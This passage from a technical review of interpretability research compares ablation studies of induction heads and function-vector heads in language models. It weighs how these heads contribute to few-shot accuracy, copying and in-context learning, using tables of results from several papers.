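|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | Llama 3 8B, InternLM2 20B | Top 1% or 3% by prefix matching | Mean output over ordinary text | Few-shot accuracy |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Top 1% to 20% by induction or function-vector score | Mean output over few-shot prompts | Few-shot accuracy, loss difference |
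| Kapl and colleagues | Ordinary, grown and looped models, 360 million to 3 billion parameters | Top 1% to 20% by either score | Mean output, over few-shot prompts or ordinary text | Few-shot answers, loss difference, loss by position |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Top 1 to 300 by induction score | Attention switched off or spread evenly | Recall of the next item in a list |

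None of the four describes freezing attention patterns, so these are presumably full ablations. Freezing matters more in these larger models than in the small attention-only models, where induction heads are in the last layer. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mostly in early and middle layers, with many attention layers after them. The measured harm therefore includes damage to later heads' attention, minus any harm those heads offset.

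### Tasks with labels to copy

Crosbie and Shutova designed tasks that a model can hardly solve from what it learned in training alone. In one, the prompt shows four-letter sequences, labeled "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. The model must then label a new sequence. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is labeled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is labeled "Bar". Without examples, both models were right about half the time.

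The top 1% of heads is about 10 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, and the top 3% is about 31. For comparison, Crosbie and Shutova removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten examples. The last column shows results for a different intervention, described below.

| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random | 3% induction, attention blocked |
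|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Word pairs, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |

Removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered its score on repeated letters by 31.6 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of a drop of up to about 32%. Removing 3% left its performance close to random guessing. InternLM2's performance fell less.

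The word-pair results are harder to explain by literal copying, because Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the new pair. For instance, "mango monkey" would not appear before "mango shark". A head that helps on this task has to match on a category such as "fruit" instead of a particular token. In one Llama head they inspected, the last token of "grape" attended to words that had followed other fruits.

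They also used ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective, and measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. Removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on the subjectivity task, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. General damage to the model should lower both accuracies, so subtracting one from the other helps to isolate the effect on learning from examples. On every task where examples helped Llama, except hate speech detection, removing induction heads lowered ten-example accuracy more than zero-example accuracy.

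### Attention knockout

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction should produce. Their method, attention knockout, sets the scores of chosen positions to −∞ before softmax, so those positions get zero weight and the remaining weights grow to sum to one. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a blocked label and 0.3 and 0.1 to two other tokens, the weights become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This is nearly the reverse of a pattern-preserving ablation, because the head can still write to the residual stream but can't attend to the blocked positions.

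Crosbie and Shutova blocked each token from attending to the tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, at the colon after the new sequence, the head could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In Llama, blocking caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads caused. In InternLM2, it usually caused a larger loss than removal, which Crosbie and Shutova interpret as a sign that the heads depend on this pattern.

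The InternLM2 result could also arise because a blocked head has to attend to something else and may then copy misleading information, whereas a mean output carries nothing specific to the prompt. The knockout also cuts off the labels, so any head that reads them would lose its input, whether it finds them by prefix matching or in some other way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these heads need to attend to the labels, but weaker evidence that they work as induction heads.

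Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified induction heads only by prefix matching. High prefix-matching scores are common and don't guarantee that a head is important. In Saldaña Ulloa's eight small models, the top head in each model scored at least 0.87, but the rank correlation between that score and the model's gain from context was not statistically significant (0.57, *p* = 0.14).

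### Function-vector heads

Some heads with high prefix-matching scores may help for a different reason, because they also encode the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Yin and Steinhardt identified these function-vector heads with an intervention:

1. They averaged a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
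3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer ("Cairo") rose.

A head's function-vector score is this rise averaged over many tasks. The scores were computed on 26 tasks, and the effect of removing heads was measured on 19 others, so that heads were not chosen and tested on the same tasks.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5% to 15%. In most models, though, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing a large group of induction heads therefore removes many heads that also carry task information.

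When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. Without these exclusions, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With them, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened in larger models. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output gave similar results.

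This is strong evidence that most induction heads contribute little of their own to few-shot accuracy on these tasks. Full ablation should also count any accuracy lost because removing these heads changes where later heads attend, and the total loss was still small. Compensation by later heads could still hide a contribution, and the exclusion rule leaves the most important function-vector heads in place to compensate.

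The exclusion also matters less when few heads are removed. In the seven models without overlap, the top 2% of induction heads are the same with or without it, and the selection differs only further down the ranking, where many of the heads perform little induction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from function-vector heads. That may explain part of what Crosbie and Shutova found, since they didn't control for the overlap between the two kinds of head. But the tasks also differed. Crosbie and Shutova's labels, "Foo" and "Bar", are always in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by copying the right one, whereas an answer like "Cairo" in Yin and Steinhardt's tasks isn't in the prompt. Repeating the letter and word tasks in the same two models, with the overlapping heads excluded from the ablation, would show which explanation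 matters more.

Induction heads do seem indispensable when the task is to continue a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On synthetic token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest was severely impaired. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

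### Two measures, two rankings

The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either group did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random heads. This is surprising given the 2022 results, but the comparison is coarse at that size, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is about one head.

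Invented numbers show how both rankings can be right:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at 50th token | Rise in loss at 500th token | Change in loss difference | Drop in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2 points |
| Function-vector heads | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 30 points |

Removing induction heads mostly harms late predictions. Removing function-vector heads harms early and late predictions more evenly, so subtracting the early loss from the late loss cancels most of the harm, and induction heads appear to matter more by this measure. On few-shot tasks, removing function-vector heads does more harm than removing induction heads because many of the answers can't be copied from the prompt.

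Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in 41.7 billion tokens of training data by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. When they recalculated the loss difference using only positions where such copying could not give the right answer, the sudden improvement during training that Olsson and colleagues had connected with induction heads disappeared. The loss difference therefore mainly measures copying, so the 2022 conclusion that induction heads supply almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models is largely a conclusion about copying.

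Kapl and colleagues found the same two rankings in three models with a full depth of 36 layers, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the looped model described earlier, and a grown model, which began training with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating them. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads reduced the loss-based score more.

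Part of the contrast may come from how they removed the heads. For few-shot tasks, they replaced outputs only from the last position of the prompt onward, while for the loss they replaced them everywhere. An induction head that acted while the model was processing the examples would have kept most of its influence on the few-shot answer. This is less likely for function-vector heads, because their score is based on their output at the last position.

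The harm from removing induction heads grows with position. Over a context of 4,096 tokens, it eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. Removing a larger number of induction heads also reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

The grown model's history helps explain this. Of its 12 strongest induction heads, 10 descended from two heads in the original four layers, so it had several near-copies of the same head. Removing these one at a time could badly understate their combined effect. But Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the differences between models could be chance.

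### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They did this for 5,000 orderings and recorded the models' next-word predictions. Several models favored the word that had followed the repeated word's first occurrence, as an induction head would, but only weakly. The highest average probability for this word in an intact base model was about 7%, in Gemma.

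Removing 100 induction heads from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral reduced this probability from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. The contrast was much weaker in the base version of Gemma, where removing induction heads reduced the probability from 7.1% to 0.2% and removing random heads reduced it to 0.5%.

A second test was closer to ordinary few-shot learning. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, with an exact copy after each list, and ended with a new list for the model to reproduce. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably. For the other models, the table shows how often they followed a recalled letter with the next one on the list.

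| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Induction heads clearly matter for this task, but the size of the contrast with random heads depends on how many heads are removed. With 25 heads removed, the base Llama model did slightly worse after losing random heads (0.46) than after losing induction heads (0.54). With 100 removed, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 0.25 after losing induction heads and 0.00 after losing random ones. Removing that many heads has probably damaged the model too much for the comparison to be evidence about induction. Bajaj and colleagues also didn't match the random heads by layer, but drew them from anywhere in the model outside the 300 heads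 with the highest induction scores.

In the word test, they also spread each chosen head's attention evenly over the text, which had a weaker effect than switching the head off. They call this mean ablation, but it differs from replacing a head's output with its average over many texts. A head with uniform attention still passes on some information from the current text, in the form of an average.

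### Needed at test time or needed for learning

All these experiments removed heads from finished models. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that this shows only what a model needs at that stage of training, not whether the formation of induction heads caused in-context learning to develop. A finished model may depend on induction heads even though it would have found another solution if they had never formed. Or it may have needed them to learn something that now works without them, in which case removing them would do no harm.

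Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for the second possibility. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later declined. They saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which work better and so later replace them.

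They also consider that a function-vector head might combine induction with some other mechanism, so that its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance considerably, which is evidence against this account. The early-version account doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Both accounts are based on observing how heads change during training, which can't show that the induction stage was necessary.

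Şahin and colleagues tested this in a paper first titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each from scratch on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. In the text "a b c a b", the second "b" would be excluded because "a b" has occurred before. The model still received these tokens as input, but it was not trained to predict them.

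After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer training signals doesn't alone explain the loss of copying.

Şahin and colleagues then tested the finished models on 34 "abstractive" tasks, which require generating an answer instead of finding it in the input. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one can appear among the examples by chance. They also used prompts that excluded it.

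| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary model | Model trained without the copying signal |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, right answer excluded from examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer excluded from examples | 4.7 | 18.1 |

With standard prompts, the two models performed almost equally well overall. When the prompt excluded the right answer, the altered model did significantly better on 26 tasks and worse on two. On the sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which shows how much it relied on answers in the prompt.

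The near-tie is the more reliable evidence, because copying hurts performance when the right answer is excluded and every answer in the examples is wrong. Part of the altered model's advantage in that setting may therefore come from copying less rather than from learning tasks better. Still, if these abilities required strong copying to develop first, the altered model should have done much worse in both settings. In the setting that excludes the right answer, both models also acquired the abilities at about the same point in training.

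The altered model still had induction heads. Its ten highest prefix-matching scores averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 1. Şahin and colleagues replaced those ten heads' outputs one at a time with averages over ordinary text and found that six of the heads had been making the repeated token less likely. Prefix matching may be hard to prevent completely. When they inserted the output of a layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among its random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The altered model therefore shows that abstractive learning can develop with much weaker induction, but it doesn't show that abstractive learning can develop without any.

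Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model and mattered for its performance. This counts against the idea that they have to develop from strong induction heads, although weak induction heads could still have contributed. The main results come from one training run per condition, with accuracies of around 20%. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Strengthening induction heads instead of removing them gives results consistent with this. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz gave models with up to a billion parameters practice at copying by adding sequences of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, to their training data. These sequences appeared less often as training went on. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At the largest size, the best of three variants with this practice averaged 24.3 on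 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did the most relative harm to the models trained only on natural text. The extra practice seems to have spread induction over more heads without making the model depend on it more.

Barez and colleagues contrast ablation with the 2022 experiment that blended neighboring keys, which also intervened on how the circuit forms. That experiment's results are good evidence that being able to form the circuit causes the loss-based score to improve. The score mostly reflects copying, so these results don't conflict with those of Şahin and colleagues, whose altered model lost copying but kept its ability on tasks where copying doesn't help.
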